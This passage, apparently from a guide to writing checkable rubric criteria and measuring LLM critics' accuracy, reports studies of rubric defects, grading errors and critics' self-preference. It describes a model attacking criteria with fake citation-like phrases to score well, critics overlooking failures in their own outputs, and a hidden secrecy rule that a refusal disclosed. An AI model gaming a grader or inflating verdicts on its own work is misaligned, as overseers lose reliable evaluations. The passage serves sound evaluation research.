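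People who cannot agree on exact weights for the criteria may still be able to determine a winner if they agree on a range. Pan and colleagues let each weight vary between 0.20 and 0.40 on 30,425 chatbot comparisons in which people had judged four criteria and named an overall winner. If A is better on three criteria and B on one, A's weighted lead is u(w) = 1 − 2w, where w is the weight of the criterion that favours B. Since w cannot exceed 0.40, u(w) is at least 0.20 and A wins.

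Suppose the rubric allows safety to weigh as much as 0.55. If safety is the only criterion that favours B, u(w) can fall to −0.10, and the rubric no longer determines a winner. The author can therefore prevent the other criteria from overriding safety without choosing an exact weight for it.

Without any range, a rule that required the winner to be better on something and worse on nothing decided 78.0% of the comparisons. Adding the range of 0.20 to 0.40 raised this to 80.5%. The extra decisions, which depended on the added priority, disagreed with people's overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the others.

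Even an exact decision rule depends on who judges the criteria. In another dataset, four people compared each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also gave an overall preference. Pan and colleagues applied the rule that a response wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. With each person's own judgments of the criteria, the rule contradicted that person's overall preference in 16 of 2,707 cases. When they kept the rule but used the average judgments of the other three people, it contradicted that preference in 780.

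Critics had the same difficulty. On 23 pairs where all four people agreed that the criteria conflicted, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 usable judgments, despite having the explicit rule. In all 16, it applied the rule correctly to its own assessment of the criteria, but that assessment differed from the people's. A reader who saw only the final verdict might blame the rule, but a separate verdict and quotation for each criterion would show where the disagreement began.

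## How do you write a criterion whose violation can be verified?

A criterion is verifiable if its author can describe in advance what would count as breaking it. "The reply includes a return address" meets that standard because anyone can read the reply and look for one, but "The reply is helpful" does not.

### From a complaint to a criterion

Suppose a shop uses a model to answer customers' emails and wants a critic to review each reply before it goes out. The shop could write its criteria in seven steps:

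1. Collect real failures. Staff read the replies that led to complaints. Several approved a refund without saying when the money would arrive, and others gave the wrong number of days.
2. State the failure as an observable condition. "Sets clear expectations about refunds" only describes an aim. "A reply that approves a refund gives the number of days until payment, and the number matches the refund policy" describes something a reader can look for.
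3. Split compound conditions. The draft becomes two criteria: the reply gives a number of days, and any number it gives matches the policy. A reply with no number then counts as one fault instead of two.
4. Name the evidence of a violation. For a wrong number, the critic quotes the reply and the policy. Nobody can quote a missing number, so in that case the critic quotes the sentence that approves the refund and reports that the rest of the reply gives no number.
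5. State the exceptions. Store credit arrives immediately, so a reply that offers it needs no number.
6. Choose the verdict for missing evidence. A reply without a number fails. If the critic never received the refund policy, it answers "cannot assess" when asked whether the number matches.
7. Fix the priorities. The shop also limits replies to 120 words. It decides that breaking either refund criterion fails the reply, while going over the limit only earns a comment.

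Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple test cases drawn from real failures, such as those in a bug tracker or support queue. Starting from real failures also makes rubric writers less likely to add rules against faults the generator never makes. But these sources include only the faults that somebody noticed, so a rubric built from them will have gaps.

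Some evidence suggests that critics judge more accurately when criteria name observable features. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, five critics scored essays on several traits. All five were most accurate on cohesion, where each level's description named observable devices. They were least accurate on grammar, where the levels differed only in words such as "many", "some" and "few", though grammar may also be harder to judge for other reasons.

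Splitting a criterion needs care, because the effect on scores depends on whether it requires "all of the following" or "at least one of the following". Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, split both kinds of criterion in HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 medical conversations, and had a model regrade the same answers. Splitting the "all" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points in the conversations that contained them, because answers could now earn partial credit. Splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 8.4 points with one grader and 15.9 with another, because an answer that chose one good option now earned only a fraction of the points. The ranking of the six models did not change.

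An author should therefore usually split requirements joined by "and", but keep a list of alternatives as one criterion if meeting any one of them is enough. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) warns against splitting one repeated pattern into many nearly identical checks. If a catalogue must give a price for each of 40 products, one criterion will usually do.

Published critic prompts differ in how they handle missing evidence. With the prompt in *RubricArmor* (2026), the critic fails an answer when required content is missing. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) requires a concrete counterexample for a violation, and its critic returns "unknown" when evidence is missing or ambiguous. It also lists in advance what would support or refute each criterion, and a program changes any verdict without valid cited evidence to "unknown".

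Both rules make sense because missing evidence is a violation when the work itself should have contained it, but shows nothing about the work when someone else should have supplied it, as with the refund policy. Anthropic also recommends letting a critic answer "Unknown" so that it doesn't invent a verdict.

The author still has to decide how a criterion that the critic cannot assess affects the score. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes evaluation software of the same name that can skip the criterion, give it zero or partial credit, or count it as failed. Suppose an output meets seven of ten equally weighted criteria and breaks two, and the critic cannot assess the last. Skipping that criterion gives 7 out of 9, or 78%, while counting it as failed gives 70%. With a pass mark of 75%, the output passes in the first case and fails in the second.

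Exceptions prevent false rejections, but each one makes the criterion harder to apply. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that models' verdicts move closer to people's when a rubric includes examples, and further away when it is too complex. When Roy and colleagues revise criteria, they allow at most 150 words and two clauses about answers that exploit the wording.

The critic also has to apply each criterion exactly as written. The prompt in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) tells the critic that "exactly", "at least" and "every" are not interchangeable and that partly meeting a criterion counts as failing it. The *RubricArmor* prompt forbids the critic to add its own requirements.

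### Programs, models and people

Once a criterion is precise, its author can choose who or what checks it. Anthropic recommends using programs where possible, models where programs can't check the criterion, and people mainly to validate the results.

| Checker | Suitable for | Example from the shop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Exact conditions | The reply has no more than 120 words | Rejects valid answers in an unexpected form |
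| Model | The meaning of a text | The reply approves a refund | Verdicts vary and need comparison with people's |
| Person | Matters of experience or values | The apology suits a customer who has just lost a relative | Slow and expensive |

One criterion may need two checkers. A model can decide whether the reply approves a refund, and a program can then compare the number of days with the policy.

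A grading program can reject a valid answer that its author did not anticipate. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for reproducing research results. One of several problems was that the grader required "96.124991…" and rejected "96.12". With a stated tolerance of 0.01, it would have accepted the rounded number. The model scored 95% after fixes to the benchmark and a switch to a less restrictive setup.

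A model needs the relevant facts. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) requires every criterion to contain all the information needed to judge an answer without searching. "Names the correct author" would break that rule, because the critic would have to recall the name from memory.

### Three vague criteria, rewritten

Making a criterion checkable usually narrows it, so it helps to record what each rewrite leaves out.

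**"Clear."** A company wants a model to explain its pension scheme to new employees, and begins with "The explanation is clear."

- "A new employee can understand the explanation." This version names the reader, but the critic has to imagine what that person knows.
- "The explanation defines every technical term." A critic can check this, but people may disagree about which terms are technical, and a definition on the last page would count.
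- "The first time a term from the attached list appears, the same sentence or the next one defines it." To show a violation, the critic quotes those two sentences.

The final version covers only one cause of confusion. An explanation could define every listed term and still present its points in a confusing order. The company could catch some of the confusion this version misses by asking three new employees to read the text and work out their monthly contribution.

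**"Handles errors properly."** Here the work is code that logs users in.

- "The code rejects invalid passwords." "Invalid" could mean wrong, empty or too long.
- "The code rejects an empty password and a missing password." A program can test this, but code that rejected everybody would pass.
- The final version has four criteria: an empty password does not log the user in, a missing password does not log the user in, the correct password does, and every blocked attempt appears in the security log.

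The tests for empty and missing passwords and the log check come from an example by Anthropic, which also advises testing cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it shouldn't. The criteria don't specify an error code, because the task didn't require one. They also don't cover unlisted errors, such as a database failing halfway through a login, or whether the error message helps the user. A critic asked about "errors" in general might have raised either point.

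**"Well sourced."** This criterion applies to research reports.

- "Every claim has a citation." A report could satisfy this by citing irrelevant pages, and it would need a citation even for the fact that Paris is in France.
- "Every figure cites a source that contains that figure." This is the rule from the earlier example about bus journeys, and it left open whether a source "contains" a percentage that readers must calculate.
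- "Every figure cites a source that states it, or that states the numbers needed to calculate it. If the figure is calculated, the report shows the calculation."

The last version settles the dispute about the percentage, but it checks only whether sources support the figures. For research, Anthropic also suggests checking whether the answer includes certain key facts and whether its sources are authoritative. For the transport report, the criteria could be "includes the five facts on the attached list" and "takes passenger numbers from the transport authority or the national statistics office". A report that meets all these criteria could still have faults that an expert reader might notice, such as misrepresenting a source in a sentence without figures or ignoring a study that contradicts its conclusion.

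### Nine defects in rubrics

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) presents a list of nine common defects, developed from 85 rubrics. Three experts criticized the rubrics, GPT-5.2 grouped their criticisms into categories, and the experts revised the categories over four rounds. Pairs of annotators agreed on 87% of labels when they used an earlier list of eight defects.

| Defect | Task | Defective rubric |
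|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Summarise a study | The summary is "clear and sufficiently detailed" |
| Ungrounded | Add up 30 invoices | The totals are correct (the rubric doesn't give them) |
| Non-atomic | Summarise an article | Ten points for being clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging |
| Missing | Write a 200-word email with a subject line | Points only for tone, grammar and spelling |
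| Misaligned | Write a haiku about winter | Includes at least five academic citations |
| Rigid | Write Python code to read a data file | Uses one particular library, though others would work |
| Redundant | Write an essay | Separate points for clear writing, clarity of prose and being easy to understand |
| Hackable | Give a recommendation | Lists at least ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not |
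| Wrongly weighted | Write a memo on whether to continue a freeze | One point for the right recommendation, five for the filename |

Some of these defects resemble acceptable criteria. A file that isn't valid JSON fails both "is valid JSON" and "has the required keys", but the two criteria aren't redundant because a valid file may lack a key. Roy and colleagues merge two criteria only if no output could do well on one and badly on the other.

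People and models tend to make different mistakes when they write rubrics. Qi and colleagues found misaligned or rigid criteria in 63.2% of human-written rubrics and 20.0% of model-written ones. Subjective criteria appeared in 52.6% of human-written rubrics and 86.7% of model-written ones. A reviewer should therefore look especially for needless strictness in an expert's rubric and for vague words in a model's.

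### Detecting the defects automatically

Qi and colleagues tested whether measurements can identify these defects by damaging expert-written rubrics for professional work and command-line tasks. They produced 720 damaged versions covering every defect except wrong weighting, which they tested separately. For most defects, a model rewrote the chosen criteria, for example by replacing precise conditions with words such as "appropriate". For the missing-criteria defect, a program deleted the chosen criteria.

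The researchers then took 17 measurements of each rubric, including the number of criteria, their relevance to the task and the amount of repetition. On the 480 versions with about half their criteria damaged, a simple classifier using these measurements identified the defect correctly 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a frontier model that read the rubric directly and 12.5% expected from random guessing.

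The classifier had an advantage because it received the change in each measurement from the undamaged original, which the model did not see. The change in the number of criteria alone is a strong clue to the defect. On average, deleting criteria removed 7.3 of them, duplicating criteria added 7.3, and merging them removed 3.9. If those changes identified the three defects perfectly and the classifier guessed among the other five, it would be right half the time. The method therefore seems best suited to comparing a revised rubric with its previous version, since an author checking a first draft has no original to compare it with.

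Some defects barely affected the measurements. Removing the facts needed to verify a criterion changed no measurement by more than about a third of a standard deviation. Merging criteria even raised their average relevance, because a merged criterion covers more of the task. Selecting rubrics by average relevance will therefore favour merged criteria.

Models also disagree about which criteria are defective. Dixit and Hosseini had five models look for these defects in medical rubrics, and the share of criteria labelled non-atomic ranged from 11.4% to 29.6%. In an earlier test against expert labels, GPT-5.2 recognised subjective rubrics well but correctly identified none of the hackable ones. An automatic check can suggest which criteria to review, but finding no defects is weak evidence that a rubric is sound.

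### Checking the weights

A rubric can contain only good criteria and still reward the wrong work. To check the weights, Qi and colleagues used the content validity ratio, which C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975. Each member of a panel says whether a criterion is essential. If n of the N members say yes, the ratio is

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2).

The ratio is 1 if everyone considers the criterion essential, 0 if half do and −1 if nobody does. Qi and colleagues call a criterion "core" if its ratio is above zero.

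A related calculation gives the share of the score an output keeps if it fails one core criterion and meets all the others. If that criterion has weight w and the weights add up to W, the output keeps

1 − w/W.

Suppose five people rate the criteria for the memo in the table of defects:

| Criterion | "Essential" votes | CVR | Original points | Revised points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends keeping the freeze | 5 | 1.0 | 1 | 5 |
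| Reports the median error | 3 | 0.2 | 5 | 3 |
| Has the correct filename | 1 | −0.6 | 5 | 1 |
| Has clear headings | 0 | −1.0 | 5 | 0 |

A memo with the wrong recommendation keeps 15 of 16 points (94%) under the original weights and 4 of 9 (44%) under the revised weights.

Qi and colleagues applied these checks to 60 expert-written rubrics. GPT-5.5, playing a panel of five different experts, rated how essential each criterion was. In 12 rubrics, the panel rated every criterion equally essential, so there was no order to compare with the weights. In 10 of the other 48, the criteria it rated less essential tended to carry more weight. These ten cases are disagreements between a model and the rubric's author, and the author may sometimes have been right.

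Core criteria carried an average of 83.5% of the points in the expert rubrics, yet an output that failed one of them still kept 95.0% of the score. The main reason is probably that the rubrics have many criteria. If a rubric has 20 equally weighted core criteria, each is worth 5%, and raising the weight of one lowers the weight of the others. To make every core criterion decisive, an author needs a separate rule, such as "fail the work if it breaks any core criterion".

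### Testing a draft

An author can test a criterion by making a single edit to an acceptable output so that it violates the criterion. For the refund criterion, the edit would delete only "within 14 days". The critic should pass the original reply and fail the edited one. If both pass, either the criterion's wording doesn't cover the violation or the critic missed it. If both fail, the criterion may be too strict, or the critic may be reacting to something else.

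Another useful test is an edit that should not change the verdict, such as replacing "within 14 days" with "within two weeks". If the critic rejects the new version, it may be reading "number of days" too literally, and the criterion's author can clarify the wording.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of this kind on medical criteria from HealthBench. A small model wrote one answer to meet each criterion and another to violate it. The critic, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When the researchers kept the answer and reversed the criterion, the verdict changed as expected in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's.

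Qwen2.5-7B is small and old, so current critics may do much better. Some pairs may also not have differed as intended, so a person should judge the pairs before the critic does. If the person can't tell which output breaks the criterion, the criterion's wording or the pair needs revision. If only the critic can't tell, the problem is probably the critic.

A test of a criterion should use the verdict on that criterion alone, because an overall score can hide a single violation. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) compared good medical answers with nearly identical flawed ones. Rubrics widened the average difference in score, but the good answer still got the higher score less than 40% of the time.

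The other test is whether independent readers agree. Anthropic says two experts should reach the same verdict without consulting each other. They should also mark the evidence for their verdict, since two readers can fail the same work for different reasons.

Rao and Callison-Burch measured how disagreement between two AI models varies with the type of criterion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash applied 931 expert-written criteria to reports from three AI research systems and disagreed on 21.5% of the 2,793 judgments. The researchers sorted the criteria into types by keyword, so one criterion can belong to several types.

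| Type of criterion | Judgments | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 30 | 36.7% |
| Critical analysis | 513 | 27.9% |
| Mentioning something | 1,107 | 21.5% |
| Explanation | 2,061 | 21.1% |
| Comparison | 597 | 19.8% |
| Enumeration | 27 | 14.8% |
| Depth | 84 | 14.3% |

The high rate for critical analysis is unsurprising, because those criteria require judging things such as strengths and limitations. The rate for quantitative criteria is harder to explain, since numbers ought to be easy to check, but it comes from only ten criteria applied to three reports each. Rao and Callison-Burch caution that the table does not show that rewriting criteria would reduce disagreement. Gemini passed the report and Claude failed it in 452 of the 600 disagreements, so much of the disagreement may come from Gemini's greater leniency.

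High agreement, like high accuracy, means little if almost every output passes. In another experiment, Rao and Callison-Burch compared Gemini 3 Flash's marking of chemistry students' answers with human marking. On one criterion, that elements combine to form compounds, the model and the human markers agreed 93.1% of the time. But nearly every student met the criterion, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0. A useful test set needs enough violations, and edited pairs are an easy way to supply them.

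The same experiment included a faulty criterion. The rubric awarded points for explaining a relationship "fully" and, separately, for explaining it "partially". On the "partially" criterion, Gemini agreed with the human markers only 15.6% of the time, and it tended to give credit where they did not. One likely reason is that a full explanation also includes a partial one, while the markers seem to have treated the two as alternatives. Adding "does not apply to a full explanation" to the "partially" criterion would remove that ambiguity.

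### Do checkable rules crowd out what matters?

A team that insists on verifiable criteria may check only what is easy to check. It could write ten rules about the definitions and length of the pension explanation, and none about whether employees understand their choices. Each of the three rewrites above left something out, and a generator that follows the rubric closely is unlikely to include it.

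Expert rubrics seem to have gaps. Dixit and Hosseini found, by a majority vote of their five models, that the rubrics for 89.1% of the conversations in HealthBench Professional lacked a criterion that the prompt implied. However, the models often disagreed about defects, and no people labelled the defects. The physicians may also have left out criteria for reasons unrelated to how easy those criteria were to check.

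Roy and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They had a model try to score well while defeating a criterion's purpose. It succeeded in 46.4% of attempts against their own relatively concrete criteria, but in only 33.0% against a rubric with four broad ones. One concrete criterion required responses to derive all their claims from evidence. An attacker could appear to meet it by using technical vocabulary and phrases that look like citations, even though nothing supported the claims.

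Roy and colleagues suggest that the figure is lower for broad criteria because they allow so many kinds of response that an attacker has trouble finding a clear violation. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that broad criteria catch more faults.

Concrete criteria can also improve once their author knows how they fail. Roy and colleagues added clauses that exclude known tricks, such as instructions not to reward certain features. When they revised the criteria without trying to preserve agreement among critics, the attack's success rate fell to 29.9%, below that of the broad rubric, but agreement also fell, from 0.531 to 0.488.

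No revision can make a rubric complete, so keeping some judgment outside it is a better safeguard. The critic can answer an open question, such as "What else might go wrong for the reader?", in comments that don't affect the verdict. A person can also read a sample of the work, including some that passed every criterion. If they reject an output that passed, the team can write a new criterion for that failure.

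Reading also reveals good work that the rules reject. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and was marked as failing, although its solution was better for the customer. Before rewriting the criterion, the test's designers would have to decide whether the airline would want its assistant to use the loophole.

For a eulogy or a short story, the overall effect may matter more than anything a rubric can list. A critic can still check that the eulogy gets the names and dates right, but someone who knew the person should decide whether to use it.

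## How accurately can a model tell whether a rule was broken?

When the criteria are well written, the best critics judge long research reports about as accurately as trained people do. They are somewhat less accurate on long coding sessions. Cheaper models applying unfiltered criteria get 20% to 30% of verdicts wrong. A critic can be much worse at judging its own work, even when a program could check every criterion.

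### Research reports and coding sessions

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 items, each pairing one output with one criterion. Of these, 1,615 involve research reports, which average 7,100 tokens (the words and word fragments that models read). The other 843 involve coding sessions, which average 49,400 tokens and record everything a coding agent did, including its commands, their results and its failed attempts.

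In one example, condensed from a real case, an assistant had hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused and said that the workspace had a strict rule against exposing secrets. The critic had to judge whether the assistant had quoted or paraphrased its hidden instructions. The critic passed the response because the assistant had kept the key secret, but the refusal had disclosed the hidden rule.

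Two groups of people labelled every pair independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers rechecked the rest to settle the final labels. Among the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best balanced accuracy on reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 had the best on coding, at 89.4%. The two human groups averaged 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on coding. GPT-5.4's coding score fell between those of the two groups, which were 94.8% and 86.2%. The comparison slightly favours the people, because whenever both groups gave the same answer, that answer was counted as correct.

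The table gives balanced accuracy for each type of criterion.

| Type of criterion | What it concerns | Median of 18 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports: format | Structure and presentation | 93.8% | 95.6% |
| Reports: numbers | Dates, counts and limits | 90.7% | 93.8% |
| Reports: facts | Claims and evidence | 88.9% | 93.8% |
| Reports: logic | Reasoning and conditions | 86.9% | 95.7% |
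| Coding: task | The requested changes | 81.5% | 87.1% |
| Coding: planning | Keeping track of progress | 81.1% | 92.6% |
| Coding: tools | Correct use of tools | 76.4% | 90.3% |
| Coding: rules | System and project rules | 76.3% | 89.0% |

For a typical model, the hardest criteria in reports were about logic and facts, and the hardest in coding were about tools and rules. To judge a criterion about tools, the critic may have to inspect every relevant command in a session. Small differences between the coding scores mean little, because only 145 of the 843 coding pairs contain a violation, an average of 36 per type.

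These scores apply only to clean criteria, because Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the source criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable before building the benchmark. One of these required "the most up-to-date information" without giving a date or source to compare with. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary rubrics are often messier.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (autumn 2026) reports lower accuracy on two benchmarks that kept their original yes-or-no criteria. Three fast, cheap models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) gave the right verdict 76.1% to 79.2% of the time on chemistry students' answers and 70.4% to 79.6% of the time on medical chatbot replies. Two decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation, scored between 75.4% and 81.0%. The criteria probably explain only part of the gap with RuVerBench,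 because the models were also from cheaper tiers and the chemistry labels came from teaching assistants and were not rechecked as RuVerBench's were.

### Partial matches and added requirements

Peng and colleagues read the critics' wrong verdicts and found two common mistakes. The first is accepting partial evidence. For example, one criterion required a table row to include a study's title, its statistical test and the topic of industry diversification, but Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion instead.

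A critic may misjudge whether a rule was broken by adding a requirement to it. A report correctly described GitHub's filters for code that matches public code, but Claude Opus 4.7 failed it for not explicitly calling the filters a necessary safeguard. A critic may also substitute a rule of its own. One criterion required a response in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an English response because the user had written in English.

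A critic model that is strict on one kind of work can be lenient on another. GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps as required in coding sessions, but accepted partial reasoning in reports. Claude Opus 4.7 overlooked missing steps in coding sessions, but was strict about facts and format in reports.

Different models also make mostly different mistakes. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap in errors was 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding. Peng and colleagues call this surprisingly low, but it is higher than chance. The models got roughly 7% of the report criteria wrong, so if their errors were independent, another model would share only about 7% of any one model's errors.

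### Prompt wording, batches and repeated votes

Peng and colleagues used a fifth of the benchmark and six models to test three common ways of running a critic.

The first experiment varied the prompt. A flexible version allowed equivalent wording, and a strict version required the output to meet the criterion explicitly and completely. On reports, these changes moved balanced accuracy by between −4.0 and +2.4 points. On coding, the strict prompt raised balanced accuracy by 11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 8.5 for GPT-OSS-120B, but lowered it by 9.2 for Kimi K2.6.

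The researchers conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to wording. The evidence is mixed, because Kimi K2.6 was the strongest of the six on coding, yet its score changed more than GPT-OSS-120B's. The coding sample was also small. If violations were as common in it as in the full benchmark, it contained about 29, and changing the verdict on one of them would change the overall score by nearly two points.

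Checking several criteria in one call saves money but can greatly reduce accuracy. On coding sessions, GLM-5.1 lost 4.9 points with two criteria per call and 35.4 with five. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 8.9 and 31.6. Every model lost accuracy with four or five criteria per call, probably because the evidence for each one was scattered through a long session. Formatting problems may account for some of the loss, since the researchers gave unreadable answers a random label. On reports, batching had effects ranging from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3.

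Checking all of a rubric's criteria at once seems safer for short texts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that language models did about as well relative to decision models when they read a whole rubric at once as when they read one criterion at a time. Reading the whole rubric cut the language models' costs by 18% to 45%.

The third method was to ask the same model several times and take the majority verdict. If each vote is independently right with probability p, a majority of k votes (k being odd) is right with probability

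P = Σ C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k−j), summed from j = (k + 1)/2 to k.

If each vote independently has a 0.8 chance of being right, taking the majority of three votes raises the chance of a right verdict to 0.90, and five votes raise it to 0.94. If each vote has only a 0.4 chance, three votes lower it to 0.35 and five to 0.32. Majority voting therefore reduces random errors but reinforces consistent ones.

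In the experiment, majority voting improved results by up to 1.2 points on reports and 4.5 on coding, mostly within the first three to five votes. But GPT-OSS-120B lost 3.6 points on coding with nine votes. On 19.8% of the coding criteria, most of its nine runs were wrong, so the majority vote got none of these criteria right, while a single vote got 10.5% of them right.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* combined verdicts from different models instead, and found no panel significantly more accurate than its best member. Unlike the four-vote veto on student feedback, a majority vote doesn't make a panel stricter.

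### When the critic wrote the work

Objective criteria leave little room for taste, so they might prevent self-preference. Pombal and colleagues tested this with 12 models, each of which judged its own outputs and those of the other 11. They used IFEval, the benchmark with instructions such as "no commas", where a program can check every criterion. They also used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and turned each of 5,685 tests into a criterion by having the critic judge whether a program would pass it.

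For a critic J and a generator G, they first calculated how often the critic wrongly passed a failed criterion:

O(J, G) = failed criteria in G's outputs that J marked as met / all failed criteria in G's outputs.

The self-preference ratio is then

ratio = O(J, J) / average of O(J, G) over generators outside J's model family.

A ratio of 2 means the critic is twice as likely to overlook a failure in its own output. The table gives the ratios for five critics, with 95% confidence intervals.

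| Critic | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) | 1.00 (0.94–1.06) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |

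On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant. GPT-5's interval is very wide because its outputs failed only 32 criteria, of which it wrongly passed seven. The evidence from LiveCodeBench is much stronger.

GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of the 337 LiveCodeBench tests that its own programs failed, or 38.0%. That is 20 times the average of 1.9% for programs from unrelated generators. Yet 97% of its verdicts were right, because its own programs rarely failed. It gave about 70,000 verdicts in all, so correcting those 128 errors would have raised its accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points.

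The ratio also doesn't show how many faults a critic misses. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly passed 38.0% of its own failures too, but its ratio was only 1.71 because it passed 22.3% of the failures from unrelated models. For a team whose critic reviews only its own work, the 38.0% matters more than the ratio.

GPT-5's ratio may be high partly because a strong programmer's mistakes are harder to spot. To test this, the researchers compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable generator at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was 5.45 (3.07–12.80) against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.33 (6.45–39.00) against Qwen3 235B. Self-preference therefore remained large, though two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, one of which may be harder to spot.

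No program can check HealthBench's criteria, so the reference was a majority vote of five large models, one from each family. Compared with that vote, and after allowing for each model's general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself about 4.6 points too high out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B scored itself nearly 11 points too high. Including every critic's family in the reference probably hides some bias. When Pombal and colleagues left out the critic's own family, GPT-OSS-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26.

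Some HealthBench criteria penalise bad behaviour, so a critic is too generous when it wrongly says that the behaviour is absent. These criteria strengthened self-preference slightly, raising the odds that a critic was too generous to its own output by a further 8%. The subject of the conversation mattered more. The same odds roughly doubled for emergency referrals, though the interval was wide, from 1.2 to 3.9 times.

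More reasoning did not remove the bias. On IFEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% at high effort, while its ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.63. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 1.47 and 1.71 at every level of effort. Reasoning can raise both a critic's accuracy and its ratio if it helps more with other models' outputs than with the critic's own.

Mixed panels helped more. On LiveCodeBench, a majority vote of five critics from different families cut the ratio on GPT-5's programs from 20.15, when GPT-5 judged alone, to 4.18. On IFEval, the panel didn't significantly reduce any member's ratio. The fall on LiveCodeBench doesn't prove that the panel caught more of GPT-5's faults, because the ratio also falls if the panel misses more faults in unrelated models' work. If the panel passed 9% of those models' failures, a ratio of 4.18 would mean that it passed 38% of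 GPT-5's, as many as GPT-5 did alone. The panel's members also tended to pass the same failed criteria, which limits what voting can correct.

Newer models still show self-preference on some tasks. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, critics ranked eight medical answers and placed their own an average of 1.22 positions higher than other critics did. GPT-5.6 Sol placed its own 2.94 positions higher. The critics scored broad qualities from 0 to 5, and they were compared with other models because the physicians' review was incomplete. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on scientific requests, found that GPT-5.6 Sol favoured its own work by 0.83 points, about twice the gap between the top two models. Grok 4.5 favoured its own by 0.11 points.

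*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no self-preference when critics graded with a rubric. Both critics slightly preferred Claude Sonnet 5's answers. GPT-5.6 Luna gave them an average of 0.886 and its own answers 0.874, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored its own answers only 0.003 higher than GPT-5.6 Luna's. The paper treats gaps this small as noise. The evidence is limited because it covers only one model from each family. Self-preference seems to depend on the critic and the task, so a team should measure it for its own critic or choose a critic from an unrelated family.

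### How errors add up across a rubric

A critic that rarely errs on any single criterion can still be unreliable on a whole rubric. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria, and the critic judges each one correctly with probability a, whether the output meets or breaks it. If its errors are independent, the chance that all 20 judgments are correct is a^20.

The table also assumes that an output fails if the critic marks any criterion as broken. A flawless output then passes only if the critic judges all 20 criteria correctly. An output with one violation passes only if the critic misses the violation and judges the other 19 correctly, which has probability (1 − a) × a^19.

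| Accuracy per criterion | Average number of wrong verdicts | Flawless output passes | Output with one violation passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.2 | 81.8% | 0.8% |
| 94.7% | 1.1 | 33.7% | 1.9% |
| 89.4% | 2.1 | 10.6% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 4.0 | 1.2% | 0.3% |

The second and third rows use the best RuVerBench scores for reports and coding. Even at 94.7%, the critic would reject two thirds of flawless outputs. It would also reject nearly all defective ones, but often for the wrong reason. At 80%, it would nearly always raise a false alarm about some other criterion, so it would reject a defective output whether or not it noticed the real violation.

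A lenient critic with similar balanced accuracy behaves very differently. One that recognises 99% of met criteria but only 80% of broken ones has a balanced accuracy of 89.5%. It would pass 81.8% of flawless outputs, but also 16.5% of those with one violation. Balanced accuracy alone is not enough to predict how a critic will behave at a review gate.

Errors matter less if the rubric produces a score. At 94.7% accuracy, a flawless output would score an average of 18.9 out of 20, usually within about a point either way. That is accurate enough to separate good work from poor work, but a one-point difference between two outputs would mean little.

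A critic's errors are probably not independent, because a critic that misreads one passage may misjudge several criteria that depend on it. The average number of wrong verdicts would stay the same, but fewer outputs would contain them. In the extreme case, where all 20 verdicts are right or wrong together, a flawless output would pass 94.7% of the time instead of 33.7%. A team can estimate where its own critic falls between these two rates by checking every verdict on a sample of complete rubrics.

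### Expressing uncertainty

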